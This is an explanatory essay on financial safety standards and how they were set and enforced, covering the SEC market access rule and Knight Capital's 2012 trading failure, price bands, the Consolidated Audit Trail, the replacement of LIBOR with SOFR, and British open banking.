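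The group consisted of electronic trading heads from large brokers, and its guidelines came out in January 2011. Under the guidelines, a broker should check that the stock symbol is valid before sending an order, and compare the order's value, size and price with set limits. While the order is being filled, the broker should watch price moves, positions and the total credit and capital in use. It should also look for suspicious patterns, such as the same order repeated many times.

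The checks were sensible but voluntary. Neal Goldstein of the broker Nomura said in the announcement by FIX Protocol Ltd. (2011) that most firms already ran their own checks and that a common baseline would "be looked at positively by the regulatory bodies". Firms also faced some commercial pressure. A Bank of America executive told The TRADE that clients had started asking the bank to fill in the guidelines' table of controls.

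High-speed traders needed the guidelines most but had a reason to ignore them, because checks take time and these traders compete to reach the exchange first. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and others for *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange in the study had seen at least one algorithm run out of control.

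The sample was small, and without earlier interviews for comparison it cannot show whether the guidelines helped. But many of the firms interviewed still fell well short of them almost two years later. Firms of every kind told the researchers they looked to regulators to set best practices and monitor compliance.

### The market access rule

The SEC published its proposal in January 2010, received 47 comment letters and adopted the rule that November with narrow changes. The regulator wrote the text and firms commented on it, much as in Basel.

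The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule, known as Rule 15c3-5, applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop the following before they reach the market:

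- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition
- orders that break any rule a broker can check before the trade, including orders in securities that the customer may not trade
- orders from people without permission to use the system

With limited exceptions for customers who are brokers themselves, the broker must control these checks directly and cannot rely on a customer's promise to run them. This ended "naked access", in which customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's name without the broker checking them first. Singapore's safeguards for AI agents in finance likewise include a check before an action takes effect. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

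The SEC and the industry disagreed about the cost. The SEC estimated that a broker renting the technology for two connections to each of two trading venues would pay $96,000 a year. One commenter expected to pay more than $1 million a year and another more than $2 million. The SEC answered that most of the roughly 1,375 brokers affected already came close to complying.

Some commenters feared that small brokers would leave the market, because they used larger brokers' access to pool their trades and earn volume discounts from exchanges. Another expected the number of brokers to grow as trading firms registered to keep their speed. The SEC called both outcomes speculative and guessed that they might cancel out. That guess was reasonable, but the effect on competition is still unknown.

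The rule was due to apply from July 14, 2011. After three industry groups asked for more time, the SEC postponed some requirements (SEC, 2011), and all of them were in force by the end of November.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Eight months later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins nine years earlier.

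Knight's order router split each customer order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

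In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

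On August 1, about 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff the first of 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted the shares already executed. Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

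In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short about $3.15 billion of others. Other investors were also affected, as the price of 37 stocks moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

The market access rule required controls that would have contained the failure at Knight. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and was delayed when trading was heavy.

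Before the deadline, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without looking at its other systems.

The attestation did not help either. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an accident. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all of them mistakenly believed that Knight was following the rule.

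Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what SEC (2013) describes as the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's $460 million trading loss. A larger penalty might not have changed much, because the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a strong reason to check its router. Knight lacked someone who would look for the fault, and the reviews described in the SEC's order were all its own until the settlement required it to hire an independent consultant.

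The rule raised the minimum standard of safety in one respect, by ending naked access. It also let the SEC punish Knight, which voluntary guidelines could not have done. But a requirement for "reasonably designed" controls is only as effective as the inspections that enforce it, and Knight, a large, established firm, had fallen well short of the requirement.

### Price bands

Brokers run order checks internally. During the flash crash, a few well-known shares traded for one cent. Afterwards, the SEC also wanted a safeguard at the exchanges that would work even if a broker's checks failed.

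In June 2010 the SEC approved a first version, which paused trading in a stock after a large price move. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, which came too late to prevent that trade. At the SEC's demand, the exchanges and FINRA wrote a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, that blocks such trades in advance. The SEC approved it on May 31, 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. It started operating in April 2013, after Knight's trading failure.

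The plan sets two limits around a reference price, which is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes:

lower band = reference price × (1 − p)
upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

For shares above $3, p is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. It is larger for cheaper shares. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, so the bands do not shift with every trade.

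If a large company's shares have averaged $40, the bands are $38 and $42, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside them. If a faulty algorithm pushes the lowest offer down to $38, trading continues as long as buyers take up those offers within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange halts trading for at least five minutes and reopens it with an auction. The bands limit only the speed of a price move, because they move with the average. If the price drifts down on ordinary trades until the average is $39, the bands move to $37.05 and $40.95 and trading continues.

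Price bands make a one-cent trade in a $40 share impossible during regular trading hours. It is less certain that they calm the market. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq order data to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after May 2010. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. They found no support for the idea that traders cool off during a pause.

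### August 24, 2015

The price bands' worst day came during a global sell-off that began with worries about China's economy. The bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, and The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these affected 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but that morning they could not tell what the baskets were worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, other safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading at the New York Stock Exchange in nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Because of these delays, fund prices fell rapidly and hit the bands, which stopped trading in the funds. Many funds reopened and then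 hit the bands again.

The funds' trade association, ICI, thought the bands themselves had worked and blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It had an obvious interest in defending the funds, but the SEC's preliminary report also found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the day worse.

Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that exchanges agreed that year to harmonize when and how they halted and resumed trading. A later amendment stopped other exchanges from resuming trade in a halted security before its main exchange had reopened it. The plan's first reference price of the day also changed for stocks that opened without a trade. The exchanges would use the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint of that morning's quotes, which could be very inaccurate.

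The SEC could insist on repairs because the price bands were still a pilot. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency extended the pilot by only a year, to allow more time to study what had happened in August. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The flash crash lasted minutes, but staff at the SEC and the derivatives regulator took almost five months to explain it because no single record covered all trading. The SEC therefore also ordered the same exchanges and FINRA to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would track every order in American shares and options from start to finish.

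The SEC issued the order, Rule 613, in July 2012. It approved the group's plan in November 2016, and the exchanges missed the first reporting deadline a year later. In 2019 they replaced the contractor with a subsidiary of FINRA. Large brokers began reporting in 2020, and the system was not complete until 2024, twelve years after the order. By comparison, the price bands began operating less than three years after the crash.

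The database was a much larger technical job, and disputes over the security of customers' data slowed it further. The exchanges also had less reason to build it, since price bands spared them the work of canceling absurd trades, while the audit trail mainly helped regulators. Missing a deadline had few consequences for them, so the order to build the database was a weak legal backstop. In 2020 the SEC limited how much of the cost they could recover from brokers if they were late again.

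In both the price-band and audit-trail plans, only the exchanges and FINRA can vote, and a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. Brokers and investors sit on advisory committees but have no vote. The distribution of votes matters less for the price bands than for the audit trail, because the processors that already publish share prices calculate the bands, and each firm pays for its own systems. The audit trail has a large shared cost, more than $250 million a year according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025).

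In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the system's costs to brokers, who have no vote in running it. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The court found that brokers could end up paying for everything, and held that the SEC had not justified this.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding model. For each trade, the exchange or association, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third, so brokers together pay two-thirds, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC also approved a spending cap and let the operators delete data more than three years old. It expected these and other cuts to save $50 million to $70 million a year, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan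 to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take the project away from the group, rescind Rule 613, and own and run the database itself with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still have to report much the same data. SIFMA, the main brokers' association, supports the plan in Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). It has a financial interest, since its members would no longer pay for the database through fees. The SEC is taking comments until January 25, 2027.

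## The Federal Reserve's committee to replace LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was the interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, from home loans to derivatives whose payments depend on interest rates. Every business day a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow without collateral, and an administrator turned the estimates into the published rate. A bank could profit by skewing its estimate. If it was due to receive LIBOR on $10 billion for three months, a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point was worth $250,000. Authorities fined banks billions of dollars for trying to manipulate the rate, according to *Britain to scrap Libor rate benchmark from end-2021* (Jones, 2017). Banks had also almost stopped borrowing in this way, which tighter controls could not fix. For one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks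 made only fifteen transactions large enough to count in all of 2016, according to *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017). If the banks stopped submitting estimates, LIBOR would end, and most contracts had no workable instruction for what to pay instead. Borrowers, lenders and investors could then have ended up disputing hundreds of thousands of contracts at once.

### The fallback clause

A fallback clause sets the rate that applies if the original one disappears. It is the safety standard in this case. Most older LIBOR contracts had such a clause, but lawyers had written it for an interruption of a few days. ARRC (2023), the closing report of the committee that the Federal Reserve convened to replace LIBOR, describes the typical wording:

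| Contract | Old instruction | Likely result if LIBOR ended |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Ask reference banks for quotes | No agreed payment if fewer than two banks answered |
| Business loans | Ask banks for quotes, then use the prime rate or a similar one | A large, unplanned rise in the borrower's interest |
| Floating-rate notes (bonds whose interest follows the market) | Ask banks for quotes, then keep the last LIBOR | A fixed rate for the rest of the bond's life |
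| Adjustable-rate mortgages | The holder of the loan chooses a new rate | No rule for adjusting the margin on top of it |

A modern clause has a trigger, a replacement rate and a spread adjustment. The trigger is a public event, such as the regulator's announcement that LIBOR will end. The adjustment is necessary because LIBOR included a charge for the risk of a bank failing, so it was usually higher than a nearly risk-free replacement. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the adjustment is 0.26161 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over five years.

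Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2%, and the replacement rate is 5% when LIBOR ends. The new interest rate is

5% + 0.26161% + 2% = 7.26161%,

or about $181,540 for a quarter of a year. Without the adjustment the company would pay $175,000, and the lender would lose about $6,540 a quarter merely because a benchmark had changed.

### The committee and its choice of SOFR

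In November 2014 the Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), with backing from the Treasury and other agencies. According to ARRC's *Second Report* (2018), its original members were 15 large derivatives dealers. Clearing houses and others later joined without a vote, and officials attended ex officio. The Fed only invited the dealers to find a better rate than LIBOR and plan for its voluntary adoption, whereas Britain later ordered nine banks to open their customer data.

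The committee spent 18 months comparing possible rates. It rejected those based on longer-term unsecured loans to banks, because there were few such loans in normal times and fewer in a crisis. LIBOR's administrator had attested that the rate met the international principles for benchmarks, but the committee ignored the attestation and examined the market itself.

In June 2017 the committee unanimously chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. Lenders made about $754 billion of these loans each day in the first half of 2017. By contrast, the world's 30 most systemically important banks together raised less than $1 billion on a typical day in three-month unsecured funding, whose cost the most widely used dollar LIBOR was meant to measure. SOFR did not yet exist when the committee first met, and the New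 York Fed began publishing it in April 2018, so the public authority supplied a central part of the standard.

The committee broadened its membership in March 2018 to include investors, insurers and an association of corporate treasurers. In 2019 it published fallback clauses for new bonds, business loans, securitizations and mortgages. For business loans it at first offered two versions. The "hardwired" version named the replacement in advance, while the "amendment" version left the parties to negotiate one later, as was common in that market. Consensus had weakened the standard by allowing the amendment version, which postponed the problem, but the committee withdrew its support for that version in 2020.

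### Did the committee or the deadline move the market?

The first deadline came from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). On July 27, 2017, Andrew Bailey, then its head, disclosed how much effort the FCA had put into keeping banks on the LIBOR panel. He wanted them to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021, after which the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them to stay. Bailey cited the precedent of a Swiss rate called TOIS. It had been clear for some time that TOIS would not survive, but serious work on its successor began only after the parties agreed on an end date.

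According to ARRC, most firms had not taken earlier warnings seriously, and the speech led many to expect that LIBOR really would end. But firms kept signing new contracts that used it, even with a recommended replacement and a deadline four years away. ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021) estimates that contracts tied to dollar LIBOR grew from $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020. Some of the new contracts had sound fallback clauses, so the danger may not have grown as fast as the total.

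In November 2020 LIBOR's administrator proposed to keep publishing the main dollar rates until June 30, 2023, so that more old contracts could expire. The extension could also have encouraged banks to write new ones. On November 30 the three federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, responded with their *Statement on LIBOR Transition* (2020). They told banks to stop making new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, because later ones would create "safety and soundness risks", and warned that they would "examine bank practices accordingly". The statement was only guidance, but it worked as a legal backstop because it came from the agencies that inspect banks.

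The table shows SOFR's share of trading in dollar interest-rate derivatives, adjusted for each contract's sensitivity to rate changes. The late-2021 figures come from ISDA (2022), the derivatives industry's trade association, and the late-2022 figure comes from ISDA (2024). The others are from Clarus' *RFR Adoption Review 2023*.

| Period | Stage of the transition | SOFR share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Four years after the committee chose SOFR | Less than 6% |
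| November 2021 | One month before the supervisors' deadline | 19.2% |
| December 2021 | Last month before the deadline | 25.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | First year after the deadline | 59.9% |
| April 2023 | Clearing houses and exchanges convert old LIBOR contracts | 70.9% |
| August 2023 | After LIBOR's end | 76.2% |

Much of the remaining trading in 2023 used the federal funds rate, another overnight rate, so a share below 100% does not mean that firms were still using LIBOR. The timing strongly suggests that the deadlines caused the shift. After four years of recommendations, less than 6% of trading had moved, and the share then rose about tenfold in a year and a half.

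Coordination also mattered, because no dealer had wanted to quote prices in a market where few others traded. A common date removed that problem. On July 26, 2021, dealers changed the default rate for swaps among themselves from LIBOR to SOFR, on the recommendation of a subcommittee advising the US derivatives regulator. ARRC's *Year-End Progress Report* (2021) records that SOFR's share of that trading rose to between 80% and 100%. But the supervisors' deadline was then five months away, and dealers probably would not have switched together without it.

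The euro area also had an official working group and a new overnight rate, but no authority set an end date for Euribor, the main euro equivalent of LIBOR. According to Clarus, the new rate's share settled at around a third. In sterling and Swiss francs, where LIBOR ended, the new rates' shares reached 99.8% and 100% by late 2023. The comparison is imperfect because authorities had chosen to let Euribor continue, which gave firms less reason to leave it. But it suggests that a working group and a sound new rate will not displace an established rate on their own.

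### What a deadline could not do

A deadline for leaving LIBOR did not determine which rate firms would use instead. If each bank had chosen its own replacement, a company could have had a loan tied to one rate and the derivative hedging it tied to another. The committee gave the market a common replacement rate, along with formulas for calculating interest and fallback clauses that worked the same way across products.

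Business loans show how much these details mattered. In March 2021 most US banks still offered LIBOR as their main or only floating rate for business loans. Many borrowers wanted to know their interest cost at the start of each period, which was impossible with a rate set overnight. In July the committee endorsed "term SOFR", a forward-looking version produced by the exchange company CME Group, and a number of banks quickly began offering it. Between October and November, the amount of large syndicated loans to investment-grade companies that used SOFR rose from 38% to 53% of the amount that used LIBOR. For riskier companies the figure rose from 6% to 17%. The approaching deadline helped, but banks could hardly have met it without a rate that borrowers wanted.

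The committee's endorsement of term SOFR also benefited one of its members, CME Group, which licenses the rate and had joined the committee by 2018 (New York Fed, 2018). The committee had invited proposals from potential providers in 2020. It also recommended strict limits on the use of term SOFR in derivatives, and CME later wrote them into its license. Those limits make favoritism less likely, though a firm with a seat on a committee has an advantage in understanding what the committee wants.

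### Repairing old contracts

New clauses did not change contracts that firms had already signed. In March 2021 the committee estimated that $74 trillion of LIBOR contracts would still be running after June 2023.

Most of these contracts were derivatives. International regulators had asked ISDA in 2016 to write better fallbacks for derivatives, and it published them on October 23, 2020. From January 25, 2021, new derivatives that used ISDA's standard definitions included the fallbacks automatically. ISDA also offered a protocol for existing derivatives. By signing it once, a firm added the fallbacks to its existing contracts with every other signatory, without negotiating each one separately.

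ISDA counted 257 signatories to its protocol at launch (ISDA, 2020) and more than 12,000 three months later (ISDA, *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives*, 2021). That many firms could form about 72 million pairs, though most pairs had no contract. Each new signatory made the protocol more useful to the rest, so this safety standard spread much as a message format does. Firms also knew that LIBOR might soon end and leave them with contracts they could not value. The speed of adoption is therefore good evidence that the protocol was well designed, but weak evidence that firms would have signed without a deadline.

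On March 5, 2021, the FCA and LIBOR's administrator confirmed the end dates. This announcement was the trigger in both ISDA's and the committee's clauses, and it fixed the spread adjustments more than two years before most dollar contracts had to switch.

Bonds were harder to amend because many required every investor to agree to a new rate, which left them with no effective way to change it. About $1.9 trillion of bonds and securitizations would mature after June 2023. The committee drafted a model law, which New York passed in April 2021 and Alabama and Tennessee also adopted. Congress then passed a federal version, the LIBOR Act, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022. It covers "tough legacy" contracts, those without an effective fallback (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2022).

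U.S. Congress' *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022), the text introduced in the Senate a week earlier, shows how the law works. The law cancels any instruction in a contract to poll banks or use an old LIBOR value. If the contract then names no replacement and nobody with authority to choose one, a SOFR-based rate selected by the Federal Reserve applies, with the spread adjustment. The same rate applies if someone has that authority but does not choose in time. For consumer loans, the adjustment phases in over a year to avoid a sudden change in payments. The law also protects people who use the Fed's replacement from lawsuits over that choice.

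The voluntary clauses from the committee and ISDA improved only the contracts whose parties adopted them. The law raised the minimum level of safety by also covering contracts whose parties had done nothing. It could do so quickly because the replacement rate, the spread adjustments and much of the wording already existed.

### The regional banks' objection

In 2019 a group of regional banks told regulators that they supported SOFR for derivatives but thought it unsuitable on its own for loans. They expected SOFR to fall in a crisis, as investors rushed to the safety of government bonds, while the banks' own borrowing costs rose. A bank might lend at SOFR plus 2% and borrow at SOFR plus 0.5%. If a crisis pushed its borrowing cost to SOFR plus 1.8%, its margin would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to 0.2. With a LIBOR loan, the borrower would have paid some of that increase.

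Ten midsize banks similarly complained that SOFR suited large banks with strong ties to the market for loans against government bonds, according to American Banker's *Small banks tell Fed its Libor replacement doesn't work for them*. Most of the ten held few such bonds and could borrow only without collateral. They preferred Ameribor, a rate based on overnight loans between members of an exchange they belonged to.

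The objection had some merit. The committee's original members were fifteen large dealers, and derivatives made up 95% of the contracts it was trying to move, so it gave great weight to what derivatives needed. But a rate that protects a bank's margin does so at the borrower's expense, and Bailey had already questioned why a company or a homeowner should pay more interest because banks had become riskier.

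*How regional banks could shape US Libor replacement* reports that regulators set up a Credit Sensitivity Group in February 2020 to discuss the problem. In October, the regulators replied that they would not recommend a credit-sensitive rate, which rises with banks' borrowing costs (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies*, 2020). They also promised not to criticize a bank solely for using a rate other than SOFR, and the LIBOR Act later made this promise law for bank loans.

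Banks could therefore choose other rates, but few large loans used them. Bloomberg launched a credit-sensitive rate, BSBY, in 2021 with support from Bank of America, a committee member. ARRC reported that by that December there was "very little" syndicated lending at credit-sensitive rates. In July 2023 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, concluded that several of these rates fell short of its principles because the markets behind them were too thin. The rates' administrators and the auditors they had hired had attested that the rates complied. Bloomberg discontinued BSBY in November 2024.

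SOFR's success probably favored the large dealers, whose business it fit best. There is less reason to think they shut out a sound competitor, since the main alternatives shared LIBOR's original defect.

### June 30, 2023

The last dollar LIBOR panel ended on June 30, 2023, without serious disruption. Clearing houses and exchanges had converted their remaining contracts that spring, and the protocol, the new clauses and the LIBOR Act covered most others. The FCA required the administrator to publish one-, three- and six-month dollar rates until the end of September 2024, using a formula instead of banks' estimates, according to PwC's *LIBOR and reference rate reform*. This gave contracts that still depended on LIBOR another 15 months.

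The transition cost the private sector billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. At the committee's last meeting, in November 2023, the US loan market's trade association reported that the switch from LIBOR was complete for leveraged loans (ARRC, 2023).

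## Open banking in Britain, Australia and the United States

In 2017 Britain's competition regulator went further than the Federal Reserve had with LIBOR and ordered nine banks to build a standard for open banking. Open banking lets other companies, with a customer's permission, read the customer's account data or make payments from the account. Much of the benefit would go to the banks' competitors, so the banks had little reason to build the standard well or on time.

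Budgeting apps and lenders had offered similar services for years through screen scraping. The customer typed a bank username and password into the company's app, and the company's software logged in as the customer and copied the account pages.

With screen scraping, an app that needed only three months of transactions could read every account the customer held and sometimes move money. The bank often could not tell the app from the customer, or from a thief with a stolen password. The customer had to change the password to end the access. Customers who share login details with AI agents run the same risks.

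### How an open banking payment works

Suppose a customer in Britain buys shoes online for £60 and chooses to pay from a bank account. The shop uses a payment company authorized by the FCA.

1. The payment company connects to the customer's bank and presents a digital certificate. The bank refuses the connection unless the company appears in a directory of authorized firms.
2. The company sends the bank the amount and the shop's account details. The bank stores them and returns a reference number.
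3. The shop's page opens the customer's banking app and passes on a message with that number. The company has signed the message digitally, so the bank can detect any change to it.
4. The customer logs in to the bank with a fingerprint, sees the amount and the shop's name, and approves. The payment company never sees a password.
5. The bank issues a code that works once. The company exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that proves the customer's permission.
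6. The company submits the payment with the token. The bank checks that the details match what the customer approved and sends the £60.

The token works only for this one payment. A permission to read data can likewise cover only certain accounts, and the customer can cancel it without changing a password.

The rules for the signed message, the code and the token come from FAPI, originally short for "Financial-grade API". The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body, publishes it. FAPI is a security profile, which means that it narrows the options in a more general standard, in this case OAuth, which many websites use to give one another limited access. Anyone who steals an ordinary OAuth token can use it. Under the version of FAPI that British banks adopted, the bank ties the token to the company's certificate, so a thief would also need the company's secret key.

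Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters analyzed an early version of the standard mathematically in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019). They modeled the messages and an attacker who could interfere with them, found several successful attacks, proposed fixes, and proved that the fixed protocol was secure within their model. Few financial safety standards have had such a rigorous outside check. But the proof covers only the protocol, and a bank can still make mistakes in its own software.

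Customers can also approve a series of payments in advance, called variable recurring payments. According to Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard, the customer chooses who can take payments, sets limits and can cancel in the banking app. For example, if the limits were £100 per payment and £300 per month, the bank would refuse a request for £150, or a fourth request for £100 in the same month.

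### The order to nine banks

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2016 that older and larger banks did not have to compete hard for customers, while smaller and newer ones struggled to grow. Its remedies included open banking, which would let customers share their transaction history with an app that compared accounts, or with a rival bank when applying for a loan. The CMA imposed this remedy through its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*, issued in February 2017.

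The order required the nine largest current account providers to create and pay for an implementation body, which had to agree on common standards and make them available free of charge. The order set out only the main requirements. Pinsent Masons' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* reported that the industry would have to settle the rest by January 13, 2018, the day Britain was also due to apply the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2.

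The CMA had good reasons to leave out the detail. *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022), written for the CMA by one of its own non-executive directors, explains that nobody could specify the technology in advance. A detailed order would have needed repeated amendment, and the CMA had only six months after its final report, extendable by four, to issue an order. Baker considered the flexibility of a less detailed order central to the project's technical success.

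The nine banks paid for the standard but did not control it. They had to appoint a trustee, who proposed a timetable known as the Roadmap, and the CMA approved it. The banks sat on a steering group with other interested parties, but this group only gave advice. The trustee made the decisions, subject to the CMA's approval. By contrast, the exchanges that built the Consolidated Audit Trail in the United States had all the votes.

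Unlike the order, PSD2 required every provider of payment accounts, not only the nine, to give authorized companies access, but it did not require a common format. The technical rules under PSD2 also made those companies identify themselves to the bank, which ended anonymous screen scraping of payment accounts. The British standard gave the companies a safer method to use instead.

### Delays and enforcement

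The CMA expected the work to take about two years and the implementation body to cost no more than £20 million. By 2021 the body had cost more than £150 million. The trustee appointed in April 2017 took a more ambitious view of the order than his predecessor, PSD2 widened the scope, and some banks were late. The CMA had also assumed that banks would lend the body their staff, but the body hired contractors. The trustee and the CMA revised the Roadmap in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020.

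In April 2019 the CMA issued binding directions to five banks that had missed deadlines, particularly for mobile apps. The delay directly affected the new services, because customers are more likely to give up on a payment if they have to log in through a website instead of the banking app. OBIE, the implementation body, notes in its announcement *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019) that the other four banks had met the deadline. This made it hard for the five to argue that the timetable was impossible.

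The CMA could take a bank to court, but at the time it had no power to fine one for breaching the order. Seven of the nine had completed the Roadmap by October 2023, almost six years after the original deadline. Allied Irish Bank and Bank of Ireland finished later, and the CMA acknowledged that the process had taken longer than it expected. The requirements had grown in the meantime, so some of the extra time went to work beyond the original task. Even so, the banks probably would not have built a common standard for their competitors without an order.

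### The failings of the implementation body

In 2020 a whistleblower complained to the CMA about the implementation body, whose legal name is Open Banking Limited. The investigation that followed included 61 interviews with 49 people, 28 of whom had complaints of their own. White (2021), in *Investigation of Open Banking Limited*, concluded that the trustee had not ensured, as the order required, that the body was properly managed.

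The trustee chaired the body and supervised the banks that paid for it. The board had two members for most of his tenure, and he was its only member after the finance director resigned. Many interviewees called the workplace "toxic". White's investigators found that management had let bullying continue and that two contractors appeared to have lost their contracts for speaking up. The body also filed its 2018 accounts 70 days late.

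Conflicts of interest were a more direct threat to the standard. Some contractors had outside business interests that could compete with the body's work. They generally declared these interests, but managers often did nothing about them. The investigators found no corruption and no proof that anyone had diverted business, but they considered the risk of diversion unacceptable. They also found that the trustee and the program director had delivered open banking effectively.

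White blamed the banks and the CMA as well as the managers, saying the body's governance "fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9", the nine banks. The banks had to use their best endeavors to make the body follow its agreed arrangements, but they had no clear role in governing it beyond paying for it. CMA staff watched the technical work closely but paid little attention to how the trustee ran the company. In late 2019 the trustee himself suggested adding a non-executive director. Baker found that CMA staff put this off until they settled the long-term future of open banking, and did not tell their senior managers about the suggestion.

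The CMA had reduced the danger of capture by keeping control of the standard away from the banks, but it did not put anyone else in a position to check the trustee. After White's report, the trustee resigned and the CMA changed the body's governance and funding, as described in its *Updated governance arrangements for Open Banking*.

### Use, reliability and fraud

Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million open banking payments in June 2026, of which 7.73 million were recurring payments between customers' own accounts. The total since launch passed one billion. The FCA's *Open banking* reports that the number of payments had recently grown by 53% in a year. At June's rate, open banking would handle about 480 million payments a year, or 1% of the roughly 48 billion payments of all kinds that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted in Britain in 2023.

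There were also 18.81 million user connections in June, 4.2% fewer than in May. Companies and officials often call these "users", but Open Banking Limited cannot identify people who use more than one service, as its *Open banking in 2025* explains. Someone with a budgeting app, an accounting program and a savings app counts three times, so the number of people is lower by an unknown amount.

In June, the nine banks' connections were available 99.80% of the time on an average that gave busier banks more weight, and 99.35% on one that counted each bank equally. Those figures are equivalent to about 86 minutes and about four hours and 40 minutes of downtime over the month. The gap suggests that the less busy connections are down more. The equally weighted average is more relevant to the minimum standard of service, but it doesn't show how the worst bank performed.

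There is less evidence on fraud. The body's June figures include no fraud rate. Baker reported that the serious risks to customers' data that people had raised at the start had not materialized, but this is not a measurement. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites a review that credited the technical standards for strong customer authentication with reducing fraud, but found that they had made paying more cumbersome. These standards require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a code sent to a phone. They apply to card and bank payments generally, so the reduction in fraud is not evidence for open banking in particular.

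Open banking does little to stop a fraudster who persuades a customer to approve a payment. The bank's app shows the correct amount and payee, and the token is valid, but the money goes to a criminal. Other British rules have required banks and payment companies to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, since October 2024. A separate change in the law allows them to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours.

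The protection against stolen passwords and unauthorized companies is much stronger. A company without a valid certificate cannot connect, so the bank does not have to trust the company's own attestation. This made data sharing safer for customers who would otherwise have given an app their password. For customers who would never have done so, open banking created a new way for data to leave the bank. The directory shows that a company is authorized but cannot control what the company does with the data afterward.

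### Britain's successor body

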